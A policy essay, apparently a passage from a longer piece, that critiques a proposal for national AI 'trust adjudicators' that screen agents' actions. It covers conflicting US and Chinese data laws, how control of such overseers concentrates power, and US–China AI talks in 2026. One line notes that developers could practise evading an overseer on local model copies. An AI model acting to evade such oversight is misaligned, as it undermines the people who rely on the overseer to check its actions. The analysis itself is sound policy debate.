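Mundie says each country decides for itself whose values apply. As MacFie transcribes him, an AI applies a country's rules when it operates in that country's "virtual sovereign environment". This works for an agent that books a haircut in Lyon, but it doesn't work when an action falls under two countries' rules at once.

Suppose a US court orders an American cloud company to hand over a fraud suspect's emails, which are on the company's server in Shanghai. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data they control, wherever it is stored. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. The company's agent prepares to send the emails to Chicago, and the trust adjudicator has to permit or refuse the transfer.

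| Where the agent counts as operating | Rules applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, where the server is | China's | The adjudicator refuses, and the company disobeys a US court |
| Chicago, where the company is | US | The adjudicator permits, and the company breaks Chinese law |
| Both places | Both | No option is lawful |

Following the stricter country's rule doesn't help here, because one country requires what the other forbids. More detailed wiki pages wouldn't help either, because the rules would still conflict even if both pages were complete and clear.

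Lawyers have ways to deal with such cases, but people have to make the choices. The company can ask the US court to withdraw or narrow its order, and the judge may weigh China's interests against those of the United States. The company can also apply to Beijing for approval, or the two governments can use their treaty on legal assistance. An adjudicator could help by recognizing the conflict, holding the emails and alerting a lawyer. But once the court's deadline passes, holding the emails has the same effect as following China's rule.

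The two countries could agree in advance that the law of the place where data is stored prevails, or the law of the company's home country. Either rule would let the adjudicator decide at once. But each favours one side, so the governments would have to negotiate, and Mundie's plan was attractive largely because it would avoid negotiation.

Rules and beliefs also differ within countries. Some US states ban abortion pills that doctors in other states lawfully prescribe by post, so an online pharmacy's agent couldn't work out what to do from a single page of US rules. If the adjudicator fell back on shared beliefs, a minority that rejects them would have little protection unless the country's rules provided it.

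### Who gains power from the overseer

Control of a widely used overseer would be very valuable. The overseer reads every action before it takes effect, so the company running it could learn its rivals' customers and prices. The company could also delay their agents' orders by a few seconds, or treat its own agents more leniently. Outsiders would struggle to prove any of this if the company could change the overseer with a software update.

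Under Mundie's design, each country chooses who enters its rules, and those people need not answer to voters. A government could enter a ban on criticizing its leaders, and every compliant AI product in the country would then refuse to help anyone write or send such criticism. Police enforce existing censorship laws slowly and unevenly, but an adjudicator would enforce them completely, before the words reached anyone.

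Governments can also control foreign overseers through the companies that supply the models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that on 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. In response, Anthropic withdrew one of them, Claude Fable 5, which it had released to the public three days earlier. A French regulator whose overseer ran on Fable would have lost that overseer even though no French official had decided to remove it. The US government later lifted the restriction on Fable.

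Few countries could easily build a replacement. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The US government also resists control by its suppliers. A presidential memorandum from June orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. If an AI overseer refused the government's own unlawful request, that might count as such a limit.

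The usual protection against concentrated power is to divide it. A legislature could write the rules, an agency could run the overseer and a court could hear appeals, with a public record of every change to the software. A country could also run an open model on its own computers, which no foreign government could switch off remotely. But developers could practise evading the overseer on their own copies of the model, so the country would give up some security for independence.

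### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Friedman and Mundie's plan depends on the United States and China, and accounts differ on what the two countries have agreed. On 1 July, Pentland wrote of an agreement on architecture for AI agents. Two weeks later, MacCarthy and Schonander described only a proposed dialogue about risk. The official statements support MacCarthy and Schonander's account.

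After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. The talks began in September as part of wider trade negotiations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

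President Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the clearest commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both texts set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

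Neither text mentions agents, trade systems or a shared architecture. Pentland names no document. He was writing before the September agreement, so he may have meant the outcome of the May summit or technical work that followed from it. The AI talks took place within trade negotiations, so there could be an unpublished understanding about agents in finance. But on the public evidence, the two governments have agreed only to talk and to warn each other, not to build anything.

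The United States and China came closer to a rule on military AI in November. After the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar joint statement about nuclear weapons in 2024, which MacCarthy and Schonander describe as less than a formal agreement.

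The understanding also doesn't define "involved." An officer who spends 1.2 seconds approving each target on an AI's list is involved, and neither government has published a standard that would rule this out.

A shared system of adjudicators seems a long way off. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes global AI regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), while China wants the United Nations to be the main forum (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Each country is also gathering its own partners. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and that 34 have joined the United States in a statement on AI and economic growth.

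MacCarthy and Schonander want to limit the US–China talks to technical experts comparing how they test models and reduce risks, without negotiating binding rules or even shared norms. Such talks could help each country build better overseers of its own, but they wouldn't decide what happens to the emails in Shanghai.
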